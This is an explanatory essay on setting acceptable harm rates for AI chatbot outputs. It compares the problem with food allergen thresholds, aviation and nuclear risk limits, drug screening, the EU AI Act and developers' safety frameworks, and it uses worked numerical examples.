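# Acceptable harm rates for AI outputs, and what food allergen thresholds and warning labels can teach about setting them

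## From a rate per output to a number of people harmed

An acceptable harm rate is a numerical limit on how often an AI system may give an answer that hurts someone. The question of where to set that limit arises because chatbots answer so many messages and no developer knows how to make every answer safe. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, while developers' pre-release test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands. A failure too rare to appear in a test of that size can still happen many times a day in public use.

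Somebody therefore has to decide how many such failures to tolerate. Risk managers use a risk acceptance criterion, a rule that sets in advance how much risk is acceptable and on what basis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that safety-critical industries write these criteria in terms of severity (how bad the harm is) multiplied by likelihood. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. The paper lists how to tie AI criteria to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

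Food regulation is a useful comparison for AI because in both cases the harm falls on a small group within a large public, and because food regulators have already tried both a numerical limit and a warning. The limit, called an allergen threshold, is an amount of an allergen such as peanut protein that experts judge an allergic person can eat "without appreciable health risk", in the words of WHO's *In brief*. The warning is a "may contain" label (formally, a precautionary allergen label), which says that a food may contain an allergen by accident. FAO, the United Nations' food agency, says that over 220 million people have food allergies and describes a labelling practice in which even the slightest possibility of contamination led to a warning.

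### Terms

An output is one response by an AI system to one message. A conversation contains many outputs, and a user often holds many conversations in a year. The harm rate per output is the share of outputs that cause a defined harm, or that reviewers judge likely to cause it. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines harm as physical, psychological or otherwise consequential damage to individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. That definition is reasonable for a policy document, but "consequential damage" is too vague to count in a log of conversations. A numerical limit needs a narrower definition, such as an answer that encourages a suicidal person to attempt suicide.

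The vulnerable subgroup is the people who are much more likely than the average user to be harmed by a given output. Children and people in a mental health crisis are the usual examples. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much vulnerability matters. They collected health and financial advice from three leading models of 2025 and had another AI model rate its safety from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, the rater scored the advice at about 5, "safe". When the researchers added profiles of highly vulnerable users, written by health care and finance professionals, the same advice scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For users of low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or 6. The researchers did not check the rater against human experts on a large scale, and they trust the direction of the result more than its size.

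The subgroup harm rate counts only the outputs that reach the vulnerable subgroup. Allergen thresholds are likewise based only on people with the allergy. The FAO/WHO expert committee, convened by the United Nations' food and health agencies, started from doses that researchers predict, using feeding trials, will cause a reaction in no more than 1 percent or 5 percent of the allergic population. The denominator excludes people without the allergy. If it included them, and one eater in a hundred were allergic, a dose that made half of all allergic people ill would have a reaction rate of only 0.5 percent.

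### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose an AI system produces one billion outputs a day and one in a million is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful outputs a day, or 365,000 a year. If every user receives 20 outputs a day, the system has 50 million users.

Suppose also that all the harmful outputs go to a vulnerable subgroup of 50,000 people who receive 0.1 percent of the traffic. Together they receive one million outputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the subgroup's harm rate is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the average.

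What does one person face over a year? Let *p* be the chance that any one output is harmful and *n* the number of outputs the person receives. Each output is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the outputs are independent, all *n* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 20 outputs a day, *n* is 7,300 for a year. At the average rate of one in a million, the formula gives a person about a 0.7 percent chance of receiving at least one harmful output that year. At the subgroup's rate of one in a thousand, the chance is about 99.9 percent, and a typical member receives about seven harmful outputs.

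In this example, members of the subgroup are almost certain to receive a harmful output and everyone else has no chance of receiving one, so the 0.7 percent figure doesn't describe any individual user's risk. An analyst who applied the average rate to all 50 million users would predict that about 364,000 people would receive a harmful output, nearly all of them just one. In fact, about 50,000 people would receive seven each. Attaching a warning to every output would be a poor remedy, since only one warning in a thousand would reach a person at risk.

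Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, did the same calculation for American car travel in the 1970s. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A person who makes 800 trips a year for fifty years makes 40,000 trips, for which the formula gives a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury. They suggested that this difference in perspective explained much of the friction between motorists, who thought about the next trip, and safety officials, who thought about a whole population of drivers.

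They also tested the two framings, odds per trip and lifetime odds, on 79 volunteers, mostly students. Of the 41 who saw the odds per trip, 4 (about 10 percent) expected the information to change their use of seat belts. Of those who saw the lifetime odds, 39 percent expected to wear belts more. Support for compulsory protection was 54 percent in the single-trip group and 78 percent in the lifetime group. The framing may not explain all of the difference, because the single-trip group also read a short argument against seat belts and the lifetime group read one in favour. Nobody checked whether the volunteers later changed their seat belt use. Still, the same effect probably influences regulators and company boards.

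### When failures cluster

The formula assumes that one harmful output makes another neither more nor less likely (independence) and that the rate of harm stays the same over the period (stationarity). The rate might change, for example, if the developer replaces the model partway through. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to arguing that a system is safe enough to use, cautions that statistical estimates of this kind are sensitive to both assumptions.

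Independence is the more doubtful assumption for chatbots, because each output depends on what came earlier in the conversation, so one harmful output may well be followed by others. Suppose the harmful outputs in the example come in runs of 100, each within a single conversation. The subgroup's rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the yearly total is still 365,000, but the harmful outputs now come from only 3,650 conversations. If these conversations fall at random among the 50,000 members, the chance that a given member has at least one in a year drops from 99.9 percent to about 7 percent. Roughly 3,500 people have such a conversation, and each of them receives at least 100 harmful outputs.

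Harmful outputs can also be concentrated among a small share of people. If 500 members of the subgroup received all of them, each would get two a day and the other 49,500 would get none.

Jones and colleagues use a more general formula that gives each query its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest probabilities. The formula doesn't assume that all outputs are equally risky, but it still assumes that they fail independently, so it would not capture a conversation in which one bad output makes the next more likely.

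At a fixed average rate, clustering means that fewer people receive harmful outputs, but each of them receives more. Whether that is better or worse depends on the harm. A wrong dose of medicine can do all its damage in one output, so the number of people matters most. When a chatbot feeds a user's delusion for weeks, the damage comes from the long run of outputs, and the same outputs spread across many users might have hurt almost no one. A limit on the rate per output would treat the clustered and spread-out patterns the same, because their average rate is the same.

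### Choosing the event

The example has already produced several different probabilities for one system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that this is a legal problem as well as a mathematical one. The Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but that probability has no definite meaning until someone specifies the event.

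Their illustration is a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain. It could mean that rain fell at some point on 40 percent of similar days in the past. It could also mean that rain will fall for about 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain by evening is close to certain. Or it could mean rain over 40 percent of the area. With an AI system, the event might be that one particular interaction causes harm, or that some interaction causes harm during the year. The yearly probability is much higher because it accumulates across users and over time. In the invented example, with independent outputs, the choices look like this:

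| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A random output is harmful | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A random output to the subgroup is harmful | 1 in 1,000 |
| A random user meets at least one harmful output in a year | about 0.1 percent |
| A random member of the subgroup meets at least one in a year | about 99.9 percent |
| Somebody, somewhere, meets one today | practically certain |

Every row is correct, and a provider free to choose will be tempted to choose the top one. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They think the danger is real because the Act leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies that build and deploy the systems, and a low enough result can release a company from legal duties. They also describe how a company can equate the probability of a harm with its observed frequency, collect very little data, and report a risk of zero if it observes no harm. They propose requiring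 estimates under several interpretations.

This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not document a company doing it. Older industries leave less room for it because their criteria specify the unit. Ziosi and colleagues cite limits per flight-hour in aviation and per plant-year in nuclear power.

Harm on Instagram has been measured both per view and per person, with very different results. Meta, which owns Instagram, publishes a figure it calls prevalence, the share of content views that land on a given kind of prohibited material. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that bullying made up 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram in late 2021. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), submitted to the United States Senate by a former head of user safety at Facebook who later consulted for Instagram, states that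 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the previous seven days. An email in Bejar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) put the share of all users with some bad or harmful experience in a week at 51 percent.

Part of the gap arises because a low rate per post adds up over many views. At Meta's published rate, someone who views 300 posts a day (a hypothetical figure) would see about one bullying post a week. The rest comes from different definitions. Meta's figure covered only content that it removed without a user report, while the survey asked people what they had experienced as bad, whether or not it broke a rule. Bejar's own numbers needed a similar correction. An early figure of 24.4 percent for unwanted advances was the share among teenagers who had already reported some bad experience, while the 13 percent is the share of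 all users that age.

### Bad outputs, exposures and injuries

Even after the event and the period are settled, a rate may count bad outputs, people exposed to them, or injuries that follow. Product-safety standards, which Ziosi and colleagues recommend as a model for AI, similarly distinguish a hazard, a hazardous situation and a harm. In food, the hazard is peanut in a chocolate bar, the hazardous situation is an allergic person eating it, and the harm is the reaction. In AI, a bad output is a dangerous piece of text, an exposure is a vulnerable person reading it, and an injury is the harm that follows if that person acts on it or gets worse because of it.

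The number of injuries is the number of bad outputs, times the share that reach a vulnerable person, times the share of those exposures that cause an injury. In the earlier example, the system produces 1,000 bad outputs a day. If a filter stops half of them before anyone reads them, and one exposure in 100 causes an injury, the system injures about 1,800 people a year, assuming nobody is injured twice. If one exposure in 10,000 causes an injury, it injures about 18. The rate per output is the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only that rate cannot tell which case applies.

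Harms also differ in severity. The simplest way to combine severity with probability is to multiply them. Gasiola and colleagues call the product expected risk, and object that it can make an extreme harm count as a minimal risk if its probability is tiny. They read the AI Act as requiring severity to be considered first and probability second, which would mean setting separate limits for a death and for a bad night's sleep.

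Allergists can observe the last step directly, since volunteers in feeding trials eat measured doses under medical supervision. An AI company mostly sees text. It can wait for complaints, but the Instagram figures suggest that these would reveal little of the harm. Bejar told Meta's chief executive that 1 percent of the users who had a bad experience in a given week reported it.

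## Numerical risk limits in other industries and in current AI rules

AI developers see few of the injuries their systems cause, but they still have to decide how many to accept. Other industries have dealt with rare, serious harm in different ways. Aviation and nuclear regulators set maximum probabilities for such harm. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's harm against its benefit. Before prescribing a particular HIV drug, doctors test each patient for a gene variant and withhold the drug from anyone it is likely to hurt.

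### Fixed limits for airliners and nuclear plants

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures in an airliner's systems by severity and gives each class a maximum probability per flight-hour. The current limits, from the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, are roughly these:

| Class of failure | Effect on people | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
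| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The probability is an average, which an analyst calculates by predicting how many times the failure will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of that type and dividing by the total hours they will fly. For a failure exactly at the catastrophic limit, the expected number of occurrences in a fleet that flies 100 million hours is 0.1.

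The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. It concluded that all such failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. It was impractical to check that total by analysing every hazard and adding up the results. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight-hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable.

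The best-known number in safety engineering comes from an accident rate, a rough percentage and a round guess, but decades of flying have tested it. A chatbot developer who wanted to derive a limit the same way would need to know how often chatbots seriously harm people now, and would have to wait for a similar record of use before trusting the result.

The FAA also requires more than meeting the numerical limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA is this cautious because nobody can fly a billion hours to check the calculation. Engineers get such small numbers by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion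 hours. The multiplication is wrong if one leaking pipe can disable both systems, and the FAA treats any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

An AI developer who relies on several safeguards has the same problem. If a chatbot is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a filter built from the same model checks its answers, both may misread the same message. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is.

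British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the risk of death. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The scheme grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, whose 1986 report recommended guidelines on tolerable risk to individuals and to society. The Health and Safety Executive (1988), then the responsible regulator, drew up the guidelines.

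Its successor for nuclear sites is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Most nuclear activities fall between the two limits, where inspectors concentrate on whether the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This duty legally applies below the lower limit too, although inspectors seldom press for more there. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a new valve costs £2 million and prevents harm that an economist would value at £1 million. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably have to install it under the British test. Lack of money alone does not excuse the operator.

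The two limits are mostly policy rather than law. The main exception is the legal caps on radiation doses. An operator above the upper limit may continue if it can show that it has no practicable way to reduce the risk quickly. Some nuclear stores are in this position because the material inside them can't be switched off. In practice, inspectors use the limits to decide where to look and how strongly to press for improvements, while most of the reduction in risk comes from the operators' duty to keep improving.

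### Weighing a medicine's harm against its benefit

A fixed risk limit does not account for a product's benefits. Medicines regulators approve a drug if they judge that its benefits outweigh its harms for the patients who will take it. They have no general maximum for serious side effects, because a patient may reasonably accept far more danger from a drug for a fatal disease than from one for headaches.

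Drug regulators also review their decisions after approval, because trials can miss rare reactions. A trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 6 percent chance of including a case of a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000. Regulators collect reports from doctors and manufacturers after a drug goes on sale, and they can add warnings, narrow its approved use or withdraw it.

Doctors accepted a high rate of harm from abacavir, an HIV drug. _HLA-B*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir_ (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) describes an immune reaction that affected 5 to 8 percent of patients in the first six weeks. It caused fever, rash, and stomach or breathing trouble, and it grew worse with each dose. Patients who had the reaction needed to stop the drug immediately and permanently, because taking it again could be life-threatening. Such a rate of harm would be far too high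 in aviation. Doctors prescribed abacavir anyway because it worked well against a deadly virus, had few other serious drawbacks, and caused a reaction that developed slowly enough for an alert doctor to stop it.

### Finding the people at risk

In 2002 two research groups independently linked the reaction to a gene variant called HLA-B*57:01. That made a different remedy possible, leaving the drug unchanged but no longer giving it to people with the variant.

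Mallal and colleagues tested the idea on 1,956 patients in 19 countries, in a trial sponsored by the drug's manufacturer. They randomly assigned 980 patients to a gene test before treatment and withheld abacavir from the 55 who carried the variant. The other 976 could start the drug without a test, as was normal at the time. Doctors looked for reactions over six weeks and checked each suspected case with a skin patch test. Among patients who took the drug, 2.7 percent of the untested group had a confirmed reaction, compared with none of the 802 in the screened group.

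The reaction rate based on doctors' diagnoses alone fell much less, from 7.8 to 3.4 percent. The symptoms resemble those of infections and reactions to other drugs, and in earlier blinded trials doctors had diagnosed the abacavir reaction in 2 to 7 percent of patients who were not taking abacavir. Without the patch test, the screening would have looked useful but imperfect. The measured harm rate depended heavily on how carefully the researchers confirmed each case.

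Screening had a small drawback. Only 47.9 percent of carriers who take abacavir have a confirmed reaction, so roughly 29 of the 55 excluded patients lost a drug they could have tolerated. *Parsing interindividual drug variability*, a review of why patients respond differently to drugs, estimates that doctors must screen about 25 people to prevent one case. If only confirmed reactions count, the trial's figures imply about 37.

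Another doubt was whether the result applied beyond white patients, who made up 84 percent of those who received the drug. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* describes a study with 78 Black participants in which the variant predicted few of the reactions. But the earlier review cites a later study, SHAPE, that counted only confirmed reactions and found that every affected patient, Black or white, carried the variant. Misdiagnosis is again the likely explanation. Where few people carry the variant, a larger share of the suspected reactions are false alarms, which the test appears to miss. US and European regulators now require the test before treatment, according to *The Importance of Patient-Specific Factors for Hepatic Drug Response and Toxicity*.

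Abacavir is close to an ideal case for screening because one genetic test before the first dose finds the people at risk, and their genes will not change. A chatbot developer would have to infer vulnerability from what people write, and someone who is well this month may be in crisis the next.

The vulnerable group may also be much rarer than in the trial, where about 1 patient in 18 carried the variant. In the previous section's invented example, it was 1 user in 1,000. Suppose a detector found all 50,000 members of that subgroup and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other users. It would flag about 550,000 people, about 500,000 of them wrongly. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to them. Offering them a helpline number would do little harm, but refusing to discuss their health could do a great deal.

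### One case, three verdicts

Combining probability with severity is harder than assessing either alone. Gasiola and colleagues describe several ways to do it, and the choice of method can change what a regulator should require. Suppose that conversations about low mood with the same invented chatbot, which has 50 million users, cause 18 deaths a year, all in the vulnerable subgroup of 50,000. These conversations also prevent 30 deaths a year by leading other users to seek help. A better filter would prevent 10 of the 18 deaths at a modest cost.

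*Expected harm* is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. Eighteen deaths among 50 million users is an average risk of about 1 in 2.8 million a year. A regulator who applied the British figure of 1 in a million to the average user would accept the chatbot as it is. The best argument for this approach is that it puts all harms on one scale and counts everyone equally. A regulator with a limited budget can then spend it where it prevents the most suffering, even if the victims are scattered and unknown.

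*Severity first* puts death in the strictest class before considering how likely it is, so the regulator would ban these conversations or at least impose mandatory safeguards. Gasiola and colleagues see this logic in the AI Act's ban on live biometric identification by police in public places, which applies, with some exceptions, whatever the probability of harm. They accept that a very low probability might justify mandatory safeguards instead of a ban. The aviation limits also give extra weight to severity. A second death can move a failure from the hazardous to the catastrophic class and make the limit a hundred times stricter, although the expected harm has only doubled.

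The reasons for assessing severity before probability are mostly practical. A regulator can often judge before release how bad an outcome would be, but an estimate of a rare harm's probability may be little better than a guess. Because effort is limited, it makes sense to estimate probabilities only for severe harms. The weakness of this approach is that it screens out small harms, however many people suffer them. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly but together create a serious risk.

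Under *balancing*, the regulator also weighs the benefits of the product and the costs of regulating it. In the example, a ban would prevent 18 deaths and cause 30, while the filter would prevent 10 and cost little. The regulator would therefore allow the conversations but require the filter. The AI Act also applies this logic when it bans emotion recognition in workplaces but permits it for medical or safety reasons. The argument for balancing is that a rule that ignores benefits may kill more people than it saves. A practical objection is that the developer usually holds the evidence on benefits and has a strong incentive to find large ones.

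A deeper objection is that the 30 people saved and the 18 who die are different people. A member of the subgroup faces a risk of 18 in 50,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,800. That is more than three times the level considered unacceptable under British nuclear policy. If 50 million more users joined, none of them vulnerable, the average risk would halve but the subgroup's risk would stay the same.

This is the best argument for limits on individual risk. One of the principles behind ONR's radiation guidance is that no individual should bear an unacceptable risk of harm. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that safety has to be balanced against the benefits people would give up for it, but adds that society may also want to control risks it considers unfair.

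Individual limits have a weakness too, because they don't change with the number of people exposed. If all 50 million users faced a risk just under 1 in 10,000, each would be below the limit, but nearly 5,000 would die every year. The Sizewell inquiry was right to ask for guidelines on both individual and social risk. For a chatbot, a sensible approach would be to cap the risk to the most exposed group first, then look at the total, and weigh costs and benefits only among the options that remain. British nuclear regulation already works in a similar way. In the example, this approach would rule out the chatbot as it stands. It would also rule out adding only the filter, since the remaining 8 deaths still amount to a risk of about 1 in 6,000 for the subgroup, so the developer would have to find something better. Whether a regulator should insist on this when the conversations save more people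 than they kill is a moral question that a formula can't settle.

### What AI laws require

The EU AI Act bans some AI systems and places strict requirements on those it classifies as high-risk. This class covers AI in products that already need safety approval and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as helping judges interpret the law. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify its risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act does not define "acceptable" with a number. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the European Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk at any point from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

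Article 5 of the Act bans AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a person or group, if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to a subgroup harm rate, but a provider could comply without estimating how many people in those groups its system harms.

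A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk class that Article 9 covers, so a conversation about low mood would not come under its duties unless the provider had built the system for one of the listed uses. The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

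The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it meets those duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a document describing how the company identifies and handles severe risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

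SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. These thresholds specify severity but not probability, and they apply to single incidents. A chatbot that contributed to 18 deaths a year, or even 500, would not reach the threshold if each death was a separate incident.

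### What developers promise in their frameworks

Both the Code and SB 53 rely on the companies' own frameworks, so their effect depends heavily on what those frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that combined the best practices already found among the 12 would have scored 54 percent.

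The risk tolerance criteria cover whether a developer says how much risk it will accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on them. Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the rest scored less than 10. None of the frameworks expressed tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, though a few described severity fairly well. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say whether it would accept a 1 percent chance of that outcome or a one-in-a-million chance. Hardly any company explained how it had chosen its tolerance or said that it had consulted anyone outside the company.

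There are reasons to be cautious about these grades. They measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, also led the earlier paper that the benchmark came from, and SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. The finding that the frameworks lack probabilities is more reliable than the exact scores, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

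Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, likewise found that developers' capability thresholds for cyberattacks, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, generally lacked explicit probabilities and often depended on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". They did find a few measurable elements. The company Magic referred to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta to the discovery of software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubled an attacker's productivity, but OpenAI later dropped that threshold.

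Capability thresholds let a developer test for a dangerous ability before anyone is hurt. This is an advantage for a risk such as an engineered pandemic, where waiting for an accident record would be reckless. The thresholds are poorly suited to everyday harms, because a model needs no dangerous new ability to encourage a suicidal user. It can do so in an ordinary conversation, and the harm depends on how often it responds this way and to whom.

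Some developers also judge *marginal risk*, the risk that their model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that one developer uses human performance as the baseline, another its own previous model, and another a competitor's model. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. In AI, however, the baseline can get worse. If every company may add a little risk to what its rivals have already released, the total can keep rising without any company exceeding its own limit. Stelling and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic frameworks. In its framework, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released equally dangerous capabilities without them.

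A proposal from July 2026 would replace the companies' separate thresholds with a common minimum. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from expected harm. For each way in which someone could misuse a model, they calculate

expected annual harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm of a success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some fraud, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8 percent, the expected harm becomes $120 million, and AI has added $70 million. A further multiplier adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is below 1 when only approved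 users have access, and it can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

For cyberattacks, the method yields a very uncertain figure. It starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime losses, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and uses the researchers' own illustrative assumptions for success rates and attack volumes. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and proposed watching for a sudden rise in the speed of AI progress. The proposal is useful mainly because it makes every assumption explicit, so an auditor can dispute it. Much of the wording companies now use would have to be restated in numbers to fit it. In the cyber domain, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's describes additional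 expected harm "at severe scale", and Anthropic's February 2026 framework has no threshold at all.

### No published limit for everyday harms

None of these laws or frameworks sets a maximum harm rate per output, either overall or for a vulnerable subgroup, for harms such as dangerous medical advice or the encouragement of self-harm. Stelling and colleagues came closest to checking for one directly. They looked for measurable limits on how often safeguards may fail, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass them should succeed, and found that no company had one. Their example concerns deliberate misuse, not a vulnerable person asking an ordinary question. Companies may have internal targets for everyday harms, but outsiders cannot hold them to unpublished targets.

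The gap is odd because everyday harms should be easier to put numbers on. Anterola and colleagues struggled to estimate *N*, *P* and *h* for biological weapons because there are so few cases. Chatbots have many conversations about suicide, medicines and eating disorders, so a developer can at least measure how often its system answers badly, though it is harder to estimate how many of those answers injure someone.

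## Feeding trials and the dose that makes people react

Allergists can use feeding trials called oral food challenges to estimate how often an exposure causes an injury. An allergic volunteer eats increasing doses of a food, usually 15 to 30 minutes apart, until a reaction appears. Clinics run these challenges to diagnose allergies and to test treatments. Research groups at the Dutch institute TNO and the University of Nebraska have collected the results for more than 3,400 patients and use them to predict how much of a food will make a given share of allergic people react.

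### One patient's threshold

Dua, Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of sleep deprivation and exercise on reaction threshold*, gave British adults with peanut allergy up to eight doses of peanut protein, from 3 micrograms to 1 gram, the amount in about eight peanuts. To confirm the allergy, they also gave each volunteer a placebo on another day, and neither the volunteer nor the investigator knew which was which.

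Researchers base thresholds on objective symptoms, which an observer can see, such as hives, vomiting or a swollen lip. They don't count itching or a stomach ache, because an anxious person may feel these after eating something harmless.

Suppose a patient eats 3 mg without trouble and breaks out in hives at 30 mg. Researchers record the threshold as an interval between those two doses. The doctor may continue past the first symptom to be sure of the diagnosis. In *The Modelling Behind the Translation from Individual Thresholds*, Remington, Westerhout and colleagues (2021) describe a patient who has one mild objective symptom at each of the second, third and fourth doses and several at the fifth, where the doctor stops. They place the threshold between the first and second doses. Using the stopping dose instead would make peanut look much safer than it is. The shared rules for reading these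 records come with more than 90 examples, according to AAAAI, the American academy of allergists.

Some intervals have only one known end. If a patient reacts to the first dose, the threshold could be anywhere below it. If a patient with a clear history of reactions finishes the largest dose without reacting, the threshold must be higher. The 2011 peanut data covered 750 people, of whom 30 reacted to the first dose and 132 did not react to the largest.

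A reaction after a 30 mg dose may come from that dose alone or from all the doses the patient has eaten in the past few hours. Researchers therefore calculate thresholds both ways, using the last dose (discrete) and the running total (cumulative).

### From intervals to a curve

Let *F*(*d*) be the share of allergic people whose threshold is at or below dose *d*. The patient who tolerated 3 mg and reacted to 30 mg has a threshold between those doses, and the probability of that is *F*(30) − *F*(3). For someone who reacted to a first dose of 3 mg, the probability is *F*(3), and for someone who tolerated a final dose of 1,000 mg, it is 1 − *F*(1,000). In the standard method, a statistician chooses a formula for *F*, multiplies these probabilities over all the patients, and adjusts the formula's parameters until the product is as large as possible. ED05 is the dose at which the fitted *F* equals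 0.05, and ED01 is the dose at which it equals 0.01.

Choosing the formula is difficult because several fit most of the data about equally well but give different estimates for the most sensitive people. For example, a log-normal and a log-logistic curve can both pass through 2.1 mg at 5 percent and 165 mg at 50 percent, but the log-normal curve then gives an ED01 of about 0.35 mg and the log-logistic curve about 0.18 mg. Remington and colleagues show the same problem in the real data from 2011, where the log-normal curve gave an ED01 of 0.22 mg and the log-logistic curve 0.1 mg from the same 750 people.

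There is no biological reason to prefer one formula, so experts used to compare the curves with the data and pick a value by judgement. The two groups now fit five formulas and average them, giving more weight to those that predict the data better. The method also allows for differences between studies, since clinics use different doses and staff. Remington and colleagues applied it to the 2011 data and got an ED01 of 0.2 mg, the value the experts had already chosen, but other researchers can now reproduce the result.

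By 2019 the database held data on 1,294 people with peanut allergy. *Full range of population Eliciting Dose values for 14 priority allergenic foods* (Houben, Baumert and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting curve. The figures below are in milligrams of peanut protein, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Share predicted to react | Discrete dose | Cumulative dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (ED01) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.7 (0.5–1.3) |
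| 5 percent (ED05) | 2.1 (1.2–4.6) | 3.9 (2.8–7.1) |
| 10 percent (ED10) | 7.1 (4.1–13.4) | 9.0 (6.2–17.3) |
| 50 percent (ED50) | 165 (99–282) | 236 (138–412) |

A dose of 2.1 mg is about one seventieth of a peanut, and 165 mg is about a whole one. Because sensitivity varies so much, a limit set for the typical allergic person would not protect the most sensitive. The estimates for those people also rest on the least data, since 1 percent of 1,294 people is only 13.

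Estimates from smaller samples are much less precise. The database had only 40 people with sesame allergy, and the confidence interval for their ED05 runs from 0.4 to 33.6 mg. Even the narrow interval for peanut covers only part of the uncertainty. Physician's Weekly reports a separate analysis of 548 challenges in 481 people whom the researchers believed to be similar to Americans with food allergies in general. The peanut ED05 in that analysis was 0.49 mg, less than a quarter of Houben's figure and well outside its confidence interval. The choice of patients and methods can evidently affect the estimate more than sampling error does.

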